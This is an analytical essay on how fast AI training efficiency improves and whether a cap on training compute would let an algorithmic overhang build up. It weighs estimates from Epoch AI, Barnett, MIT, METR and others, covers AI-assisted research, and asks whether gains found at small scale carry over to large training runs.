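Anson Ho, first author on the 2024 study, reviewed the evidence in the February 2026 Epoch AI essay that treats better data as a form of algorithmic progress. He accepts that Whitfill's criticism could be devastating for his earlier estimate, which he now puts at 3× a year using updated data, with a 95% interval from 1.5× to 64×. His best guess for all stages of training combined is 10× a year, with an 80% range from 2× to 50×, though he says this guess might change from one day to the next.

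Ho still believes the rate is several times a year because quite different methods give estimates of that size. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), he and his colleagues put scores from many benchmarks on a single scale and estimated how much of the rise in capability came from compute. Their main method gives 6× a year, with a range from 2× to 50×, but it relies on just 12 of Meta's Llama models to estimate the effect of compute alone. A direct comparison much like Scher's gives 10×, with results from 2× to 400×. Ho also lists a 2025 estimate of 3× by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, with an interval from 2× to 40×.

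Ho's simplest evidence is a comparison of two OpenAI models. The small gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. From how MMLU scores rise with compute, Ho estimates that training efficiency grew 2× to 5× a year. Post-training probably adds to that. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved results on some science and mathematics tests as much as using about ten times the compute would have.

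Research from the second half of 2026 has focused more on the cost of running models than on the cost of training them. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. That figure includes the effects of cheaper chips and anything else that lowers prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to isolate the effect of better algorithms by looking only at openly available models and adjusting for falling hardware prices, and estimated it at about 3-fold a year.

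Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combined a figure of this kind with three estimates from training. His pooled result, from October, is about 2.5× a year (range 1.5× to 7.5×). He asked whether AI research could accelerate itself without more computing power, and found that the rate of efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty. Because he mainly cared about how many AI researchers a given stock of chips could run, his figure is a poor measure of training efficiency.

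All the data behind these estimates predates the wave of AI research by AI systems in 2026, so progress might now be faster. In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, looked for signs of this in public records of algorithmic improvement. Two of the records come from contests to train a small language model and an image classifier as fast as possible. AI systems had contributed to both, but METR found no clear acceleration up to August and called this something of a puzzle. The leading laboratories keep most of their methods secret, so the public record could miss a speed-up there.

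### Catch-up and frontier progress

Scher measured catch-up progress, which is how much the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has falls over time. Frontier progress is how much the most capable models improve from better algorithms at a given level of compute. A pause raises a different concern about each.

Catch-up progress matters for cheating and for the spread of dangerous AI, because a government with a hidden cluster or a small group with a few chips would gain a great deal from copying the best model from before the pause. If consumer hardware became enough for dangerous AI, as in Bostrom's extreme scenario, limits on compute would probably stop working altogether, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). Under MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, developers would match Grok 4 in a little under six years if training efficiency improved 3× a year, but in about two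 years if it improved 20× a year.

The jump after a cap is lifted depends on frontier progress. A laboratory that can train with hundreds of times more compute wants to build a better model than any that exists, so it gains little from being able to reproduce an old one with less compute. Using Scher's 20× to estimate the jump would therefore be a mistake unless frontier progress happened to be just as fast.

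Frontier progress is much harder to measure. To know how much new methods add at the largest scale, researchers would have to know how well older methods would do with the same compute, but nobody spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model with outdated methods just to find out. Researchers instead train series of small models with old and new methods and extrapolate, which works only if the gains carry over to large runs.

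Catch-up should be faster because, once a model exists, other developers know that its capabilities are possible, may learn how its makers achieved them, and can use its outputs as training data. Scher argues that the opposite might be true if extra compute brings steeply diminishing returns at the frontier, since even a modest improvement in methods could then be worth an enormous amount of compute. He doesn't know how steeply returns diminish for practical tasks.

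### Better data and distillation

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 were released almost six years apart, so at the measured rate of 10× a year, training should have become about a million times more efficient. But Ho points out that the two designs are fairly similar, so it is hard to see how their differences could account for such a large gain.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes estimated how much individual improvements had combined to raise training efficiency. He excluded the transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data. He attributed a factor of 2 or 3 to designs that use only part of the model for each piece of text, less than 1.5 to five other well-known changes combined, and perhaps 2 to everything he might have missed. The product is a gain of less than 10 times since 2018, or about 30% a year.

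Byrnes has never trained a large language model and wrote the post quickly, so these are informed guesses. He took many of them from the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). That paper attributes most of the gains up to 2023 to the two changes he set aside. Those changes help more in larger training runs, so he thinks the 8-month halving time mostly reflects developers scaling up old ideas.

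Data is therefore the most likely source of much of the recent progress. Developers used to train on whatever text they could collect from the web. They now filter it heavily, pay experts to write new material and have AI models generate more. According to Ho, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

Byrnes tested his account on nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. He suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, better use of the chips for 2.5 and better data for 8. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations, so on his figures training compute fell 40-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Byrnes chose the factors to fit the total rather than measuring them, so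 they only test whether his account is plausible.

Distillation means training a small model on a larger one's outputs, as with DistilBERT. It is especially important for catch-up, and Byrnes thinks it is also the main reason running a model of a given quality has become so much cheaper. As the largest models improve, the small ones trained on their outputs improve too.

Distillation probably can't explain all of the efficiency gain. The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes models known to be distilled and is still 6× a year. But developers often don't disclose whether they used another model's outputs, so some distilled models probably remained in the data.

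A halt on larger models would cut off part of this progress. Developers could still train smaller models on the outputs of the most capable existing ones, so the smaller models might keep catching up quickly for a while. But as they approached the level of the existing large models, there would be less left to learn from them, and no larger models would replace them. Developers could also still pay experts for better data, which improves the best models as well as the small ones.

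The overhang at the frontier would therefore probably grow more slowly than Scher's figures imply. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce a capability, but, as Ho notes, it does not let a laboratory exceed the best existing model with the same amount of compute. About 3× a year seems a better starting point for estimating the jump after a pause than 10× or 20×. Nobody has measured the frontier rate well enough to rule out one several times higher, and it could be below 2× if Whitfill or Byrnes is right.

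| Estimate | What it measures | Factor per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training compute, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8×–6.3× (95%); 1.5×–64× with updated data |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Training compute, mostly pre-training | 3× | 2×–40× (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Training compute, mostly pre-training | 6× | 2×–50× (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison | Training compute for a fixed capability | 10× | 2×–400× (spread of results) |
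| Scher, measured | Catch-up in training compute, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) to 57× (weighted average) | 2×–30,000× (spread of slopes) |
| Scher, overall view | Catch-up in training compute | 20× | 2×–200× (80%) |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | All training compute | 10× | 2×–50× (80%) |
| Byrnes | Core learning algorithms since 2018, without the transformer | 1.3× | None given |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running a model, after allowing for hardware and competition | 3× | None given |
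| Tadepalli | Mainly the compute needed to run a model | 2.5× | 1.5×–7.5× |
| Roodman | Price of a fixed test score, including cheaper hardware | 13× | None given |

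## How much efficiency research a compute cap would still allow

These estimates describe years in which developers could run any experiment they could afford. Under a cap, the pace of efficiency research would depend on the resources it needs. One is experimental compute, the computing power used to test ideas rather than train the final model. Another is skilled people who can think of good ideas and notice early when one is failing. Researchers also increasingly rely on AI systems to write code, run experiments and interpret the results.

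A compute cap would not directly reduce the number of researchers. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of how many people matter to frontier AI development. Counting only technical staff at the leading companies would give thousands, and counting every software engineer would give tens of millions. Some of the people who matter to frontier development now work on very large training runs and would have less to do under a cap. If Stein-Perlman is right that they can't easily switch to inventing algorithms, few of them would move into efficiency research, and the field might lose other researchers if investment fell.

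A limit on the size of one training run, such as the 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty, lets a laboratory run as many smaller experiments as it has chips for. A limit on chips also restricts the total compute available for experiments. Neither limit stops anyone from running existing AI systems, so researchers could still use them.

### The experiments behind 36 innovations

The best evidence on how much compute researchers need for experiments is *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, by MIRI's Peter Barnett (2025). It lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. Barnett chose these models because they were among the best openly available ones when released and their developers had described the training in detail. The innovations range from the transformer to methods for spreading one training run over thousands of chips.

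For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total operations needed to train all the models in the paper that introduced it, including those trained only to test the effect of leaving something out. He also recorded how many operations per second the researchers' chips could perform. For the transformer, the total was 4×10^19 FLOP, on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. He got some figures directly from the researchers, but he has no hardware figure for 13 of the 36 innovations.

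Nine of the innovations, a quarter of the list, needed a negligible number of operations. Eight of those nine are more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics. Checking such a method takes only a few training steps, because it would not change the result of a full training run, but those steps sometimes require a lot of hardware. Work on one 2021 method for splitting a model across chips used the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

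Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could still have developed under a cap on the total operations a developer may use in a given period, or under a cap on hardware. About half would still have been possible with either a budget equal to the training compute of GPT-2 or a limit of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He thinks the same of American export controls on chips, since rival countries probably already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

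His full list can also be compared with MIRI's limits. The table shows how many innovations fall within a given limit, based on the total compute for all the experiments in each innovation's original paper.

| Published | Innovations | Up to 10^21 FLOP | Up to 10^22 FLOP | Up to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2022 | 15 | 12 | 14 | 15 |
| 2022–2023 | 13 | 6 | 9 | 13 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
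| All years | 36 | 18 | 24 | 36 |

Every innovation studied took less than 10^24 FLOP in total to develop, which is the most MIRI's draft allows for a single run. Two-thirds took less than 10^22 FLOP, the level below which the draft requires no approval. In practice, even more would have needed no approval, because MIRI's limits apply to each run separately and most of these totals cover several runs.

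Research may not carry on as before under a tight cap, because recent innovations have required more compute. Nearly all the innovations in the table from before 2022 needed little compute, but only one of the eight from 2024 used less than 10^22 FLOP. Leaving out the innovations with negligible requirements, Barnett found that the FLOP behind each one grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), while the hardware grew 2.14-fold (1.44 to 2.76). The computing power that a dollar buys rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the increase.

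If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. Such caps would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

But the trends measure how much compute researchers used, which may be more than they needed. Barnett found that researchers with more hardware used more operations, as we would expect if people use whatever hardware they have. Five of the eight innovations from 2024 came from DeepSeek, and a company that is about to put a method into its own large model has good reason to test it thoroughly. Compute use may have grown because researchers are running out of ideas that can be tested with little compute, or because they have stopped economising. Barnett's data fit both explanations, but a cap would slow research much more under the first.

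### What the count leaves out

Barnett counts only the experiments that appear in published papers. Failed ideas and early exploration may have used far more compute. If researchers tried twenty ideas for every one that worked, and each took a similar amount of compute, an innovation listed at 10^21 FLOP took 2×10^22 FLOP to find. A compute budget or a chip limit would then be much more restrictive than his results suggest. A limit on single runs would be little affected, because it doesn't restrict the number of experiments a laboratory can run.

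Researchers with little compute, however, would probably test ideas in smaller models and give up on poor ones sooner. Their work may therefore have needed less compute than Barnett's totals, which are a lower bound on what researchers used.

The count also leaves out most later tests of whether a method still works in a large model. These tests can take far more compute than the original experiments, and a limit on single runs would forbid the largest of them. But a developer who can legally train only small models has no immediate use for such tests. Barnett thinks strong caps could shift research toward methods that take little compute to develop and mainly help small models. Efficiency research might then continue at a good pace but produce less that a laboratory could later use in a large run.

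All 36 innovations concern pre-training. When Barnett wrote, post-training generally used much less compute, so a cap may allow more research on it than his figures imply. He warns that this could change as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Ho writes in his Epoch AI essay that some of these methods probably would have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. But if a pause began now, researchers would still have today's large models and could experiment on them within MIRI's limit for further training.

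Another weakness is that Barnett gives every innovation equal weight, although most of the gains up to 2023 may have come from the transformer and the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data. At the speeds MIRI assumes, 16 H100s could run the original transformer experiments in about 40 minutes but would need eleven weeks for the experiments behind the 2022 correction, which used 10^23 FLOP. A strict cap could therefore have delayed the 2022 correction without affecting the transformer, so counting innovations is a poor way to estimate how much progress a cap would prevent.

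Finally, the list leaves out the secret methods of the leading closed laboratories, which work at the largest scale and may need more compute for their innovations. Barnett's study gives good reason to doubt that capping single runs at 10^24 FLOP would stop efficiency research, but much less reason to think the research would continue at full speed, especially under a tight limit on chips.

### Chips freed from large training runs

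A cap that covers only large training runs could even speed up efficiency research. The chips that would have trained the next frontier models would be free for other work. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that researchers with more compute can run more experiments to test their ideas.

The reported experiments behind all 36 innovations in Barnett's list used about 1.5×10^24 FLOP in total. The training run for Grok 4 used more than 300 times as much. Even if failures and other unreported work made the true total a hundred times larger, the compute used to train Grok 4 would be enough to do all of that research three times.

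A cap on large training runs would free compute for experiments, and the gain depends on how a laboratory divides its compute. A laboratory that splits its compute equally between experiments and large runs could double its experimental compute. If compute and researchers' labour contribute equally to progress, which is a common simplifying assumption, this would raise research output by about 40%. A laboratory that already used 90% of its compute for experiments would gain only about 5%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes that laboratories report how they allocate compute. Such figures from every leading laboratory would show how large the effect could be.

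The boost to efficiency research could easily be smaller, because companies might use the freed chips to serve paying customers instead. And if researchers mainly lack large tests, thousands of extra small experiments will not make up for them. A cap that also removed chips from laboratories, or controlled their use, would prevent much of the effect. Still, the first effect of a cap on large runs alone would be to free compute for researchers.

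### Research by AI systems

AI systems increasingly do efficiency research too. They need chips to run on, so a laboratory has to divide its computing power between these systems and their experiments. But it can use existing models to research training efficiency without a new training run.

Anthropic estimated in September that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Claude has also become better at deciding what to do next, which is a large part of research. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic tested this at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

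METR found no clear sign in public records that all this makes AI improve faster, but it did find one in Anthropic's internal data. Its researchers spent eleven weeks studying that data and interviewing staff for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. This last finding matters here because a cap would remove any acceleration that came from larger training runs.

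The doubling is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Globaia's summary of the findings, the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping human researchers, and AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

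In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains step by step why a doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger effect on the researchers. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. Capabilities depend on both training compute and efficiency. If only efficiency research speeds up, it has to go perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
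2. Efficiency research depends on both labour and experimental compute. If the two are equally important and only labour increases, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or roughly four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months it takes even more labour to keep up the pace. Cotra's rough guess is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain from using internal models, which is close to Cotra's figure. Thomas Kwa, her colleague at METR, cautions that the rest of a researcher's work limits how much faster coding can increase output. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes instantaneous, the researcher gets at most twice as much done.

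Cotra's first step bears directly on the overhang. If better methods used to raise efficiency 3-fold a year, research two to three times as fast would raise it 9-fold to 27-fold a year. One company's scores on well-defined tasks are weak evidence for such a large revision, but they are a good reason not to treat pre-2026 rates as an upper limit.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. The term means AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They estimate that AI is already making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. METR's assessment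 was the largest single reason their forecasts changed so sharply, so the new forecast adds little independent evidence about the present. If the forecast is right, a pause beginning in 2028 could leave laboratories with AI systems able to do efficiency research without people.

But a pause would change the conditions that produced this acceleration. Anthropic's researchers have been getting better models every few months. Under a strict cap, the help they get from AI would grow more slowly, through better use of existing models and whatever further training the law allowed. Cotra's third step implies that a fixed amount of help cannot sustain a faster pace, because each new improvement takes more work to find. Research would speed up at first and then slow again, unless efficiency gains made the AI systems doing research more capable or more numerous.

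### When efficiency gains feed further research

Such a feedback loop could start if laboratories used each gain to train better AI researchers within the cap, or to run more of them on the same chips. Whether it would then keep accelerating depends on the returns to software research. Ho defines this parameter by how much efficiency rises when the total research effort to date doubles. The parameter is 1 if efficiency also doubles, 2 if it quadruples, and 0.5 if it rises by only about 40%.

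To see why 1 is the threshold, suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, that each doubling of efficiency doubles the research done per month, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. The table shows how long the next three would take.

| Returns parameter | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
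| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

If the return to research effort is above 1, each efficiency gain adds more research effort than the next one requires, so progress accelerates without any new chips. If it is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, so progress continues but each gain takes longer than the last.

Published estimates of the parameter fall both below and above 1. Ho notes that some of them assume efficiency has been growing 3-fold a year, while his own best guess is 10-fold. Under the definition above, using his figure would roughly double the parameter, because efficiency would be doubling 3.3 times a year instead of 1.6 for the same research effort. This would push many of the estimates above 1.

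He also thinks the estimates may be much too high, because gains attributed to research effort may have come from larger training runs. If a few innovations became more valuable only because developers kept scaling up, much of the measured progress would stop when training compute stopped growing, however many AI researchers a laboratory had.

Scarce experimental compute is another obstacle, because AI researchers can multiply quickly but still have to test their ideas on a limited stock of chips. If labour and experimental compute contribute equally and the compute is fixed, doubling the AI workforce raises research output by only about 40%. Progress then keeps accelerating only if the parameter exceeds 2. If labour cannot replace compute at all, adding AI researchers achieves nothing once all the chips are in use.

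AI researchers might get around a compute bottleneck by choosing experiments more wisely or finding improvements that work at any scale. Better data may be the easiest route, since it could raise capabilities without larger training runs. Ho observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year although training compute had grown little, and he thought better data was the most likely explanation. He still leans toward a strong bottleneck because he thinks that without one, people would already have found such improvements. He gives about a 15% chance to an extreme outcome, such as a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year of AI research becoming automated.

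METR's assessment, by contrast, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, as Mowshowitz complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The finding also concerns a company that is free to train larger models and test ideas in them. According to Scher, nobody has publicly established how severely compute limits frontier research, and analysts of automated research disagree about it. A laboratory under a cap on large runs would have plenty of chips for small experiments, so compute would limit it mainly when it wanted to test a promising method at a scale the law forbade.

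## Whether gains found in small experiments hold in large training runs

A laboratory under a cap can't test its new methods in runs larger than the cap allows. A method that saves compute only in small runs adds nothing to a jump in capabilities when the cap is lifted. The size of an algorithmic overhang therefore depends on whether gains found under the cap hold in much larger runs (Premise 2).

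Many gains found in small experiments don't hold in large training runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that lots of innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Conversely, a method that barely helps a small model can save an enormous amount of compute in a large one.

### Parallel and steeper lines

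Ho explains the difference with a graph of capability against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale. An existing method appears as a rising line. A scale-independent innovation shifts that line left without changing its slope, so a new method that needs half the compute at 10^18 FLOP also needs half at 10^26.

A scale-dependent innovation changes the slope. If the new line is steeper, the saving grows with compute. A steeper line can also start below the old one and cross it later, in which case the method harms small models and helps large ones. If the new line is flatter, the saving shrinks as compute grows and eventually disappears.

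One formula covers all these cases:

gain at compute C = gain at compute C₀ × (C / C₀)^k

The exponent k is 0 for a parallel shift, positive for a steeper line and negative for a flatter one. With k = 0.3, the gain doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. A method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2 at 10^20 FLOP would then cut it by a factor of 32 at 10^24, MIRI's limit for a single run, and by about 200 at 5×10^26, the size of Grok 4's run. The usual formula for effective compute assumes that k is 0.

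### The Transformer's growing lead

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (revised 2026), Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to identify which past innovations had a positive k. They wanted to explain why Ho and colleagues' historical rate compounds to a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, even though most known improvements seem small.

They began with ablations on a tiny Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one modern component at a time with an older one and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. The largest saving, 1.87×, came from moving the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the model in a steady range, to an earlier point in each block. A newer optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights) saved 1.67×, and a newer way of encoding word positions saved 1.44×. Most other changes saved much less.

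Together, these savings are smaller than the effective-compute formula implies. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch to the Transformer, gives 21.7×, but the measured total was 7.9×. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because the old engine doesn't fit the new parts, so this test would exaggerate how much engines had improved. For the same reason, multiplying the gains from methods discovered during a pause would probably overstate the overhang.

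The MIT team compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the previous leading design for language models, at a range of sizes. The part of the loss that training can remove fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for the Transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM. These slopes imply a k of about 0.39, so the Transformer's advantage grows roughly 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in its compute. The measured advantage was 7.9× at about 10^15 FLOP and 29× at about 3×10^16. But the slope hardly changed when the team restored four components of a 2017-style Transformer.

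They identified one other change whose benefit depends on scale, the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data. They calculated this gain from published scaling laws instead of measuring it, and assumed that developers had followed the earlier advice. The old and corrected balances perform about equally well at 10^20 FLOP, but the corrected one gives a 3.7× gain at 1.3×10^22 FLOP, the team's figure for 2023.

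At that scale, the switch to the Transformer multiplies efficiency by 352, the 2022 correction by 3.7 and everything else by about 2.6. Together they multiply it by roughly 3,360, or 11.7 doublings. The first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 10.4 of those doublings, or 88%. According to MIT FutureTech, the team's laboratory, the share was 91% in an earlier version of the paper, but that version extrapolated to the larger training runs of 2025.

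### An extrapolation over five orders of magnitude

The models in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and the largest took only around 10^17 FLOP to train. The 352× figure therefore relies on what Ho calls a heroic extrapolation of the measured trends to training runs about 100,000 times larger.

Small errors in the slopes greatly change the estimated gain over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction. The total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860× when they held the measured result at 10^16 FLOP fixed, and from 17× to 2.16 million× when they did not. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the total in both cases.

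The slopes also depend on tuning. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that small models are far more sensitive than large ones to hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training. With only 4 combinations of settings at each model size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and they needed 256 to estimate it accurately.

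Gundlach and colleagues tuned only the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, and tried eight values at each size. They acknowledge that a more thorough search might find settings that help the LSTM scale better. If so, they have overstated how much the Transformer's lead grows with size.

But they may have understated the role of scale elsewhere. They count mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text, as a constant 2× gain. In the experiments behind *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), the design's advantage over ordinary ones grew with compute. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay from the research organisation Forethought, quotes that study's estimate of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and another study's estimate of 20× at 10^20 FLOP.

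The finding that the Transformer's lead grows with scale is fairly well supported. The team observed it directly, and their figure of 77× at 2017 compute levels is close to Ho and colleagues' estimate of 60×. The 88% share is much less certain.

### Tests at two model sizes

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, examined the same issue to find out whether hardware limits can stop AI progress. They divided innovations into compute-independent ones, which help at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which mainly help large models. They tested several of these innovations on nanoGPT, a small open version of GPT-2, using models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

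In the smaller model, layer normalisation and rotary position encoding, both classed as compute-independent, each cut the compute needed by a factor of just over 1.8. Combined with FlashAttention, which saves time more than arithmetic, they cut it by a factor of 3.5. Sparse attention and multi-query attention, both classed as compute-dependent, reduce the computation in attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer relates each word to the others. However, the smaller model needed about twice as much compute with sparse attention and 1.5 times as much with multi-query attention. The larger model needed nearly the same amount of compute with either method as without it.

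Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware limits would slow progress without stopping it, because compute-independent methods would keep improving models even if the supply of computing power froze. But the largest gains in their survey of published results come from compute-dependent methods (20–50× for the Transformer and 7–11× for mixture of experts). Researchers without large amounts of compute would find it hard to test and refine such methods.

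The researchers' own tests fit poorly with their division of methods into compute-independent and compute-dependent. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell from 3.5× to 1.8× when the model roughly doubled in size, whereas a compute-independent gain would have stayed the same. The compute-dependent methods improved with size but never became useful. The researchers also stopped every run after 50,000 steps, well before the models had finished learning. These results show that gains can change quickly with scale, but they are little evidence of how gains would change at 10^24 FLOP or above.

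Henry Josephson, a member of the team, goes further in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), attributing "perhaps ~99%" of the cumulative gain to compute-dependent methods. The researcher Tom Davidson objected that developers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though very few training runs are at the frontier. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading lab now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is probably enough to reveal a promising compute-dependent method.

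This reply supports Davidson's side when applied to a pause. At the speeds MIRI assumes, 100 H100s would need almost four months to reach 10^24 FLOP, so capping single runs at that level would leave most experiments of this kind legal, though they would have to take place at monitored sites.

### Optimisers that seem to lose their advantage

Work on optimisers shows how hard it is to tell whether a gain really shrinks with scale. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW, the standard optimiser, with ten alternatives whose inventors often claimed to have doubled training speed. Many of these claims relied on comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. Changing a single setting in a widely used recipe made AdamW twice as fast. Compared with a well-tuned AdamW, the best alternatives, such as Muon and SOAP, sped up training by up to 1.4×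 in models with 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1× in models with 1.2 billion.

If that decline continued, the gain would disappear well before frontier scale. But in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a steady 1.4× gain from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when they used a fixed rule to adjust the settings to the model's size. When they adjusted the settings incorrectly, the gain vanished. They also note that a 2% error in the loss can change the estimated compute by 40%. According to *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), differences in how well researchers tune AdamW can change the measured gain by 0.2 to 0.3, almost the whole gap between 1.1× and 1.4×.

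A value below 1 in the table means that the method wasted compute.

| Change | Gain in smaller models | Gain in larger models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 7.9× (10^15 FLOP) | 29× (3×10^16 FLOP) | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Three compute-independent methods combined | 3.5× (50 million parameters) | 1.8× (110 million) | Sanderson and colleagues |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× (50 million) | 0.93× (110 million) | Sanderson and colleagues |
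| Sparse attention | 0.52× (50 million) | 0.96× (110 million) | Sanderson and colleagues |
| New optimisers | 1.4× (0.1 billion) | 1.1× (1.2 billion) | Wen and colleagues |
| New optimisers, settings adjusted by rule | 1.4× (190 million) | 1.4× (1.4 billion) | Qiu and colleagues |

A gain found in small experiments may hold in a large run only if the laboratory knows how to adjust the training settings for the larger scale. A laboratory that had spent a pause working with small models would have to make these adjustments correctly for every method it had accumulated.

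### Why little might pile up under a cap

Progress that comes from scaling up a few old ideas stops when training runs stop growing. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models that use no new ideas. The models' efficiency appears to grow 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but does not grow when compared with ordinary Transformers, over which the team assumes a constant 2× gain.

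Forethought makes the same point with figures from the earlier version of the MIT paper. As compute grew, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. If compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain would have come from the Transformer. The essay concludes that a hard cap on training runs would work better than people thought, and that there is less need to restrict research as well.

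Anyone who estimates the jump by multiplying the growth in chips by a historical algorithmic gain of 3× a year counts part of the benefit of scaling twice, because some of that 3× came from running the same Transformers with more compute.

A more recent experiment by Patel and Han (2026), *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured progress at small scale directly. They combined public training recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP. Judged by the models' scores on ten fairly easy tests, better data improved efficiency 12-fold over the whole period and better model design improved it 3.7-fold. Together they improved efficiency about 1.6-fold a year, roughly half the usual historical estimate.

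Patel and Han left out text written by AI, material from paid experts and reinforcement learning, where much of the recent progress has been. Ho also saw recent gains despite little growth in training compute, and scale can't easily explain them. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning also depends on scale, since training can reward success only if the model sometimes succeeds, but knows of no conclusive evidence. A cap would therefore probably slow the growth of the efficiency multiplier without bringing it close to a stop.

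Some gains from better data might also fade in large runs. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one can learn from almost any useful text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a large model has to train on the same text many times, which worsens the results. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped when compute was low but did harm when compute was high enough.

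### The part of the overhang that nobody can see

The same evidence is also a reason to worry about the end of a pause. If a method's gain grows with scale, a laboratory under a cap measures only the smaller gain. Forethought imagines an idea that would save 3× today but 100× if researchers found it later and used it with far more compute. The MIT team adds that some methods might make small models worse and large ones better, and a laboratory that could train only small models would probably discard them.

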